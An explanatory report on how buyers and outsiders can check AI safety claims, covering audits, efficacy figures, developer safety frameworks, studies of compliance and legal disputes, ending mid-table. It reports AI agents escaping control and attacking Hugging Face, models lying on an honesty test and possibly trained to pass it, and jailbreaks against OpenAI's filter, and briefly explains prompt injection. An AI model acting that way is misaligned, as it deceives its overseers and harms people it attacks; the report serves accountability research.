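The accounting profession's safeguard is peer review, in which an outside accountant examines a sample of a firm's work roughly every three years. According to the AICPA, the sample must include a SOC 2 report if the firm issues them. But a reviewer who reads only one report can't tell whether it matches the firm's others. The new guidance therefore tells reviewers who see warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, to compare several reports, often about five. Experts also recheck some of the reviewers' work.

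This guidance came late. The AICPA had alerted reviewers to the risks of SOC engagements in December 2022, and Maner CPA's *Completing Peer Review Engagement Profiles* lists over-reliance on SOC 2 tools among those risks. The alert came more than three years before the Delve allegations, long enough for most firms then doing this work to have been reviewed.

Accreditation serves a similar purpose for ISO certificates. The accreditation body inspects a certification body's files, observes some of its audits and can suspend its accreditation. Unaccredited certification bodies don't have this oversight.

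Peer review and accreditation don't remove the conflict of interest, because accounting firms choose and pay their peer reviewers, and certification bodies pay for their accreditation. Experiments with other kinds of auditor suggest that changing who appoints and pays them makes their reports more accurate.

A large buyer, such as a bank with 200 software suppliers, can also compare the SOC 2 reports that one audit firm wrote for different vendors, which a customer with only one vendor's report can't do. Identical test results with the same typing errors are cause for alarm, though similar policies are not.

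### Figures for how well a product works

None of these certificates gives a buyer a general figure for how often an AI safeguard works. Vendors publish those figures on product pages, in claims such as "blocks 99% of prompt injections". A prompt injection is an instruction planted in something the AI reads, such as an email telling an assistant to forward the user's files to a stranger. To interpret the 99%, a buyer needs to know which test produced it, who chose the test, and what the attackers were allowed to try.

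An advertised accuracy figure can depend almost entirely on the choice of test. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive marketing, alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, little better than chance. According to the FTC, the model behind the tool was suited only to academic writing.

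The attempts matter even more for a security product. A vendor can test its filter on a published list of old attacks, which its engineers may have used to build it. Real attackers see what fails and try something else. Even an attacker who learns nothing, with a 1% chance per attempt, has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 independent tries. Defences reported as near-perfect have failed under stronger independent tests.

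Vendor documents should report the false-alarm rate alongside the detection rate, since a filter that blocks everything stops 100% of attacks. Suppose a company receives a million ordinary emails and 100 malicious ones a day. A filter that catches 99% of the malicious emails and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary ones will produce about 10,100 alerts a day, of which 99 are real. Staff will soon stop reading the alerts because about 99% of them are false.

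A useful efficacy claim includes the test's name and date, who ran it, whether they could adapt their attacks, and the number of attempts and false alarms. If the vendor will supply only a percentage, the buyer should run a trial on its own data or ignore the number.

### When the claim is false

The FTC's case against Evolv Technologies is the clearest one about a security product. Evolv sells AI-powered scanners that look for weapons at the entrances of schools, stadiums and hospitals. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items. According to the complaint, a scanner at one school missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing, and after staff raised the sensitivity, half of the alarms were false. Evolv agreed to a settlement that forbids it from misrepresenting what its scanners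 can do and lets some schools cancel their contracts.

Workado also settled and now needs reliable evidence for any claim about its detector's accuracy. In both cases, the FTC only had to challenge a specific statement about performance, not show that the product was useless.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pursues companies that mislead investors, so its cases give less evidence of what customers were told. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. A year later the SEC and the Justice Department brought parallel cases against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. According to DLA Piper's *DOJ and SEC send warning on “AI washing”* (2025), they alleged that he raised about $42 million with false statements about the app's AI.

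States have also started to challenge safety claims. Robinson (2026) reports in *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety* that the two states sued SpaceX and related companies in November 2026 over the chatbot Grok. The states allege that the companies called their safeguards effective while Grok was producing sexualised images of adults and children without their consent. No court has ruled on the allegations.

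A certificate can also be wrong because the company misled an honest assessor. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former senior manager at a federal contractor. She is accused of making misrepresentations about government security requirements, including those of FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use (Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Indicts Former Senior Manager of Federal Contractor* (2026)). Prosecutors allege she hid deficiencies from the outside assessors and told colleagues to do the same during tests and demonstrations.

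## Reading a developer's safety framework

Unlike a certificate, which describes what an assessor has already examined, a frontier developer's safety framework consists mostly of promises about the future. Nobody can test most of them on the day of publication, but a reader can immediately judge whether they are worded so that someone could later show the company had broken them.

### What a framework contains

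Most frameworks set out the risks they cover, the capability thresholds (how capable a model must be before special rules apply), the safeguards each threshold triggers, and who decides.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a typical example. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, in which models speed up the research that produces their successors. It applies only to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI handles smaller harms under other policies.

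Each risk has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". For biology, a model is High if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. It is Critical if, among other things, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A High model needs safeguards before release and tighter security during development. A Critical model also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

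Other companies' frameworks cover different risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems with goals of their own, and the automation of research. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the decisions. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors' models already pose, the board and a separate trust must also approve. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. Its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model a risk level. At all three companies, executives of the firm that wants to release the model have the main say on whether it has crossed a threshold.

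### Can anyone check the clause?

A clause is checkable if it names an actor, a trigger, an action, a deadline and the evidence the company will produce. Anthropic's current framework has a clause that is easier to check than one in Meta's. Anthropic writes, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." Meta writes that it will regularly assess catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models and, "as appropriate, provide relevant authorities with a summary of these assessments".

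| Element | Anthropic's clause | Meta's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anthropic | Meta |
| Trigger | The date of the last report | Meta's view of what is appropriate |
| Action | Publish a Risk Report | Give a summary to unnamed authorities |
| Deadline | Six months | None |
| Evidence | The published report | A report that the public may never see |

If seven months pass without a Risk Report, outsiders can tell that Anthropic missed its deadline. Meta could send the authorities nothing for years and still comply with its framework, provided it thought that appropriate. Internal use of models also matters, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on models OpenAI had not released.

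Many clauses fall in between. Anthropic also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has already analysed. This promise has an actor, an action, a deadline and evidence, but the 30 days start when the company reaches a conclusion internally, so outsiders can't tell whether or when they began.

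The verb in a commitment is often the quickest thing to check. Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" development to make its models safer, and it could meet that commitment by considering a pause only briefly. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It later determined that its Astra model might be at that level, and eleven days afterwards, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the update was still a plan. OpenAI broke no promise, because it had only said what it expected.

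A clause can pass the test without being important. A company can publish a poor report on time. A rule about halting development also matters more than one about reports, even though it is harder to check.

### Twelve frameworks scored

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has run a far more detailed test. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. They used 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a score, quotations and reasons for each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion.

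A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework didn't mention the subject, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, 50% for a moderate one, and so on up to 100%. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". The researchers weighted the criteria by how much they thought each mattered, and grouped them under risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance, which counted equally. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

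Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A hypothetical company that copied the best provision among the 12 for each criterion would have scored 54%.

The 54% is the most useful of these numbers. A company can dismiss a standard borrowed from nuclear power as unrealistic, but it is harder to dismiss a clause that a competitor has already published. The gap was widest in governance, where the composite company would have scored 75% and the median score was 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, a long-established practice. By contrast, none of the 12 reached 25% for stating how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them.

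Anthropic's 34% is its share of the points available for written commitments, not the share of necessary safeguards it had in place. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a careful company will score badly if it publishes little, and that a company will score well if it makes detailed promises, even if it breaks them. They also scored whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was any good, so a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model could still earn points. Scoring also involved judgement, because reasonable people can disagree about whether something is "partially addressed" or "moderately addressed".

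Small differences therefore mean very little. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but without the governance group both would have scored about 23%. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this involvement, which is relevant to anyone citing the ranking.

The scores have also aged. They cover Anthropic's policy of May 2025 and Meta's original framework, and both companies have since rewritten them.

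### Promises to pause

Pausing work on a dangerous model could cost a company more than any other commitment in its framework. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, so the reviewers' conclusion is worth checking against the documents themselves.

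Anthropic's change is the clearest. Its original policy, in wording quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly" required it to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor reached the same capabilities first. Version 3.0 dropped the general commitment in February 2026.

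Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. "Highly capable" refers only to automating AI research, so neither promise covers a model that could help with biological weapons but not automate AI research. The promises also don't apply when a careless competitor is close behind, the case people worry about most. Anthropic adds that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in either situation.

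OpenAI's record is more mixed. Its first framework, in 2023, allowed it to continue developing a model only if the model's risk after safeguards was "high" or lower. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. That is still a firm requirement, but OpenAI can end the halt by writing the standard and judging that its safeguards meet it.

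The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this provision drew criticism at the time. OpenAI must first confirm that such a release has happened and judge that adjusting would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The announcement is a strength because it gives outsiders something to check. The requirement to stay more protective than a rival is weaker, because a developer can meet it without being careful if the rival is very careless. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could let standards fall across the industry.

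Google DeepMind's promises have always been conditional. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, the company wrote that if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, it would put development or deployment on hold or take other measures. In the February 2025 version, it wrote that its response "may involve" a hold, and that whether it adopted its own measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

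Meta's change is harder to classify. Meta (2025) wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold and nobody could mitigate the risk, "we will stop development and implement the measures" listed in a table. The current framework has almost the same sentence without the words "stop development and", and the table's entry for that level has changed from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations". Meta still says it will continue only once safeguards have brought the risk down to moderate or lower. It also widened the trigger. A model used to count as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and now it can count if continued development could "substantially contribute" to one. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (Meta, 2026) calls the new framework more rigorous. That is fair for the trigger, but the framework no longer explicitly promises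 to stop development.

| Company | Earlier position on pausing | Later position | Dependence on competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards (2025) | Required delay in two situations, otherwise "would strongly consider" it (2026) | Both situations depend on what competitors do |
| OpenAI | No further development above "high" risk (2023) | Halt at Critical until it has specified safeguards (2025) | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a model without comparable ones |
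| Google DeepMind | Would hold development or deployment, or take other measures (2024) | Response "may involve" a hold (2025) | Adoption of its measures may depend on others |
| Meta | "We will stop development" if it can't mitigate a critical risk (2025) | Develop only with validated safeguards (2026) | None in the rule itself |

A company that makes a weaker promise may still pause. OpenAI suspended some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

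### The case for flexible wording

Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

There was also pressure inside the company. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting them could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He did not think the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict pause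 rule can make the tests that are supposed to trigger it less reliable.

Gallagher, whose article draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, replies that this is what happens when companies write their own rules and then judge themselves. She thinks Anthropic's policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, and that someone else should write the standards. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think Anthropic broke its commitments.

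The competition argument is a good reason not to promise an unconditional pause, but it does little to justify conditions that only the company can assess. Anthropic could have promised to pause if three named rivals published the same promise. That would have protected it from stopping alone, and anyone could have checked whether the condition had been met.

The other argument for flexibility is that the science is young. Anthropic's first policy, for example, required a round of dangerous-capability tests every three months. In the account of the policy's first year on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that one round finished three days late. It found that the short interval led teams to prioritise frequent tests over better ones, and extended it to six months. So a precise rule can make safety work worse. But Anthropic could report the delay only because its policy set a deadline,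 which wording such as "as appropriate" does not do.

The science of AI safety testing is young, so developers have good reason to stay flexible about which tests to run and what result should count as dangerous. They can still say who will sign the decision and how soon they will publish the results, because those are administrative matters that don't depend on knowing more about the next model.

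### What the law now attaches to these documents

The argument for flexible wording was easier to accept while frameworks were purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework. A developer that breaks its own framework now violates the law and faces the same penalty as for false statements, up to $1 million.

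The law lists subjects the framework must address, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use. It mostly leaves the substance to the company. A developer therefore takes on a legal risk by writing "we will halt" that it would avoid by writing "we may consider halting". Stelling and colleagues add that it remains unclear what counts as a violation, and vague wording makes this even less clear.

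Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, thinks it is arguably a strength that the law is not prescriptive, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards. He may well be right about technical standards, but legislators could require a deadline and a named decision-maker without choosing any tests.

Some companies have responded by writing a separate document for legal compliance. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic says it wants its main policy to focus on the worst risks, not on every legal obligation. OpenAI (2026) followed in May with a Frontier Governance Framework, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go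 beyond current legal requirements. A reader therefore needs to know which document contains a promise before judging whether it is enforceable as part of a framework.

The law's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk is broader than the duty to follow a framework, because it applies wherever a frontier developer makes the statement. Suppose a developer writes in a voluntary report that it monitors all internal use of its most capable model, when it monitors only half. The ban would apply even if the claim did not appear in the compliance document, although the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith might protect the company. A statement such as "We would strongly consider pausing" carries much less legal risk, because the state would have to prove that the company never meant to consider pausing.

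SB 53 allows a large developer to weaken its safety framework, but the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Outsiders can easily check whether it has done so. However, the law doesn't require the justification to be a good one, so a developer could probably comply by saying that its competitors are moving faster.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. When the governor's office announced the law in December 2025, it put the maximum for later violations at $3 million and said the state's attorney general could also sue over false statements.

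The European Union's arrangement is less public. Its AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and a company can show that it meets those duties by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must write a framework that meets the Code's criteria and give the EU's AI Office access within five business days of confirming it. They don't always have to publish the full text, so the regulator may be able to check clauses that a buyer or journalist can't read.

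The European penalties are also much larger. The AI Act lets regulators fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

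## Checking from public evidence whether developers kept their commitments

Fines deter a developer only if someone can show that it broke a commitment. Regulators can demand internal records, but buyers, journalists and campaign groups have to rely on what companies, courts and critics publish. This public evidence is often enough to prove that a promised report is missing, but it rarely shows how well a company protects its model weights.

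A check from public evidence takes four steps:

1. Fix the wording and the date. Save the version in force at the time of the event, because companies rewrite these documents, and note which models it covers. In 2025 OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model", as Fortune (2025) reported.
2. List what would count as keeping the commitment before looking at the evidence. In 2023, for example, AI companies promised the White House that they would reward outsiders who reported weaknesses. A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, thought that even a programme with many such gaps arguably complied.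 A checker who hasn't decided in advance whether a programme must cover jailbreaks could reach either verdict.
3. Collect the public record. Start with the company's system cards, policy pages and blog posts, then look at court filings, outside tests and press coverage. Ask the company as well, and keep its answer. Note every place searched, because "no evidence found" means little without that list.
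4. Mark each item kept, broken or unknown. "Kept" requires evidence that the company did what it promised, and "broken" requires evidence that it didn't. Leave out commitments that don't apply to the company.

### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether 16 companies had kept eight commitments they signed between July 2023 and July 2024. The commitments covered subjects such as safety testing, protection of model weights and watermarks for AI-generated images. The researchers split them into 30 indicators and searched material the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024 for evidence on each. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise.

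One indicator came from a promise to empower "trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with harmful uses of a product. The commitment doesn't define "empower". The researchers gave a company the point if it named such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection earned the point. Adobe had described an AI ethics engineering team but published no clear evidence of the team's powers, so it scored 0.

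Wang and colleagues reported an average score of 52% in the abstract they published in October 2025. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple scored lowest, with 13%, though it had signed the commitments less than six months before the cut-off.

Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Each pair could get only one of two marks, so two people scoring at random in the same proportions would agree about half the time. Small differences between companies' scores therefore mean little, but differences in interpretation can't explain the 21-indicator gap between OpenAI and Apple.

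The scores measure what companies documented, which can differ from what they did. Wang and colleagues left out press reports and leaks, and they credited a constructive step even if the company's other conduct conflicted with it. Meta's work with two child-protection groups earned it the point for protecting children, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

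The researchers checked companies' own assessments before awarding points. Salesforce, for example, said it encouraged outsiders to report weaknesses, but it got no point because it hadn't specified that its reward programme covered AI systems.

Some developers scored higher because they received points for commitments that didn't apply to them. Anthropic received all four watermarking points by default because it made no audio or image models. Excluding that commitment would lower its score from 80% to 77%, or 20 of 26 points. The effect is larger at the bottom of the ranking, where four such points would be more than a third of an 11-point score.

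### What silence means

Protection of model weights had the lowest average score, 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, according to the abstract. The detailed scores give an average of 23% and ten zeros. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, which has full marks in the table but is listed in the text among the companies that scored zero. So five companies, or six with Palantir, had published something that earned a point.

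The study doesn't establish how many of the 16 companies protect their model weights, so it doesn't show that most leave them unprotected. All 16 may have protected their weights, even if most haven't said so. The true number could also be well below five, because the published descriptions are self-reports and the researchers didn't inspect any systems. Adobe's entry under all three weight-security indicators is "No relevant evidence found", which means its weight security is unknown. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that this commitment made little sense for signatories that largely don't develop models.

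Wang and colleagues acknowledge the usual defence of silence, that security details help attackers, and accept that complete openness about weight security could undermine that security. They also note that the companies had promised to protect their weights, not to publish how. They still scored silence as zero because the promises were public and prominent and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. They add that at least one company had met each of the weight-security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without harm.

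The researchers' last argument is convincing when it comes to disclosing that a control exists, because an attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a company has a programme to detect insider threats. It is weaker for the details a reader would need to judge whether the programme works. A score of zero is therefore a fair mark for what a company has disclosed, but a poor estimate of what it does in practice.

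For example, OpenAI received no point for an insider-threat programme, but its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) listed insider-risk programmes among the company's security measures. OpenAI may have set them up after 2024, or it may already have had them without mentioning them where the researchers looked.

A company's silence is much stronger evidence when it promised to publish something. The signatories had also promised to report their safety evaluations, as far as they responsibly could, and only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earned the point for doing so. Eleven companies scored zero here too, but a missing report is itself evidence of a broken promise. The main exception is when a model falls outside the commitment's scope. The July 2023 version, for example, covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market.

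If a company never promised to publish information about a commitment, its silence is most suspicious when answering would have been easy and safe. Anthropic has a web page that lists each of its voluntary commitments and what it has done about them. If a company with such a page left an entry blank or ignored a direct question about it, that would be a reason to ask again, but not proof that it had broken the commitment.

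### What has changed since 2024

The scores record what companies had published by the end of 2024, so OpenAI's 83% does not measure its current compliance. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check what they say. Publishing nothing about the security of unreleased weights lowered a company's score by a few points in the study, but it could now break the law, because SB 53 requires frameworks to cover that subject. The law applies only to frontier developers, though, so some of the 16 signatories may still be free to publish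 nothing.

### Google's late report and xAI's threshold

On 25 March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to anyone for free without publishing any information about safety testing, according to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. Fortune (2025) reported that critics said this broke promises Google made to the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google's head of product for Gemini explained that the release was "experimental".

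Google then published a six-page model card. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager", and that Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". Google published a longer report in late June. In August, British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers had checked the model.

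The White House commitment required public reports but set no deadline. Google therefore kept its promise as worded, although it published the full report about three months after releasing the model. The "experimental" label is a poor excuse for the delay, because the public could use and misuse the model from the first day. Because the commitments were voluntary, no regulator had to decide whether Google had kept its promise.

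A later dispute over a Google model is harder to judge. In its framework, Google promises evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that a Google spokesperson first said the earlier model's evaluations applied, and later said Google had run additional ones. Running additional evaluations would satisfy a promise to evaluate, but without the results the item stays "unknown".

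xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, had a rule that was much easier to check. Gallagher reports that it published its full framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. Under the framework, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%.

xAI's answer was that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding agents do. Her account of the rule mentions no exception for coding models. If there was none in the text, xAI broke the commitment, and an exception announced after the test can't repair that. SB 53 was not yet in force, so the promise was still voluntary. xAI later released another model that scored 49%, just inside the limit. The model may have been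 more honest, or xAI may have trained it with the test in mind.

### OpenAI and the first accusations under SB 53

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that this rating also required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation and OpenAI's response in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

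OpenAI's defence rests on a note in the system card, where it called the wording of its Preparedness Framework "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a High model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI told Nolan that the model hadn't shown this ability in proxy tests, that internal experts had confirmed the result, and that the company was confident it complied with the law. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode responded that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

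In the same system card, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use happened after the fact and would not be adequate for the safeguards report at issue. If the safeguards were indeed missing, the verdict depends on two questions:

| Reading of the framework | Model lacks long-range autonomy | Model has long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| A High cybersecurity rating is enough (critics) | Broken | Broken |
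| The model must also have long-range autonomy (OpenAI) | Kept | Broken |

OpenAI therefore kept its commitment only if its reading is right and the model lacked the ability. OpenAI admits that it has no robust test for long-range autonomy. The system card also gives some reason for doubt. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis, but the center's own experts took part in that work, so it doesn't show that the model could have done the same on its own.

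OpenAI's reading would be more persuasive if the company had clarified the framework before the release. OpenAI has said the existing text could suggest that any High model needed the safeguards. That supports the critics' reading, but nobody with authority has decided which reading is right, so the mark has to be "unknown". The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding appears to have followed by early December 2026. The state's November lawsuit alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies, but it relies on older laws.

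*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a simpler accusation, which the Midas Project made in September. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no tiers.

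OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied. It said its Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices match legal requirements. This reply doesn't explain where the tiers are, and according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control at all.

Whether OpenAI kept this commitment also depends on the exact wording. If it promised only to assign tiers, it may have done so privately, so we don't know whether it complied. If it promised to publish them, it broke the promise three times. OpenAI could settle most of the dispute by publishing twelve numbers. The Midas Project exists to find violations, but anyone can check this one by reading the three system cards.

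### When a developer reports its own lapse

Some of the best evidence against developers comes from their own statements. Anthropic disclosed the three-day delay in its capability tests, and OpenAI's admission about its monitoring is among the strongest evidence in the Codex dispute.

The Codex system card contains other unflattering results. OpenAI's testers spent 1,375 hours attacking one of its cybersecurity filters and found six jailbreaks that worked on every request in a small test set, or about one every 229 hours. The UK AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on 78% of the forbidden requests in its test, with up to 200 tries at each. The two tests used different requests and standards, so the hours aren't directly comparable. Still, OpenAI could have made its filter look stronger by publishing only the first result.

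OpenAI's disclosure of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had much worse consequences for the company. Within days, outside experts argued that the models behind the break-in had met OpenAI's own definition of Critical (Fortune, 2026). Fifteen states demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and California later sued.

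SB 53 apparently didn't require a report of the break-in. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold. But OpenAI had little chance of keeping the attack secret. According to the California Attorney General, the company said it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face.

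When a company admits that a control failed, readers should usually trust that control less and the company's other reports more. Suppose two developers each have ten lapses in a year, and one publishes six while the other publishes none. Ranking them by published lapses would favor the one that published none. For the same reason, a rise in admitted lapses may mean that a company's controls are getting worse or that it has started looking harder for lapses.

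How much an admission should raise trust depends mainly on how much it hurt the company and whether the company could have kept quiet. Admitting the three-day delay did Anthropic little harm, and a company could admit several such slips to appear candid while hiding something serious. OpenAI's statement about its monitoring deserves more credit because outsiders would have struggled to discover the weakness and the statement exposed the company to a legal accusation. The disclosure of the July attack deserves less credit because the victim already knew about it.

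A developer's public account may also be incomplete. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that California alleges OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted communications about selected incidents. The state also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times. If both allegations are true, OpenAI described only some of the incidents in detail, and readers can't treat its public account as a full record.

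Critics who treat every admission as a scandal give companies a reason to stop making them, but ignoring admissions would let a company admit the same failure every year without consequences. A legal duty to report would make disclosure depend less on companies' goodwill. Ziosi argues that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI itself asked the state in August to expand the safeguards in SB 53.

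Until such a duty exists, readers should check whether a company that admits a lapse also explains when the lapse began, who discovered it, what the company changed, and how it searched for similar cases. Companies are most likely to leave out the search, and without it nobody can tell whether a company that admits to one late round of tests had others.

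## Using independent ratings of AI developers

Checking one developer's promises against the public record is slow, and a buyer may be comparing six developers. Many people therefore use independent ratings, which are scores or grades that an outside body gives a company, usually based on public evidence. Ratings save time, but each one combines dozens of judgements into a letter or number, and readers need to know which of those judgements were debatable.

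### How the AI Safety Index is made

One of the broadest ratings is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute made it in five steps:

1. Staff chose 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release, and sorted them into six domains.
2. They picked nine companies, mostly those whose models ranked near the top of a public leaderboard in April.
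3. They collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of it came from company documents, along with safety benchmarks, press reports and outside assessments. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.
4. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. The indicators within a domain had no fixed weights, so each expert decided which mattered most.
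5. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains.

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
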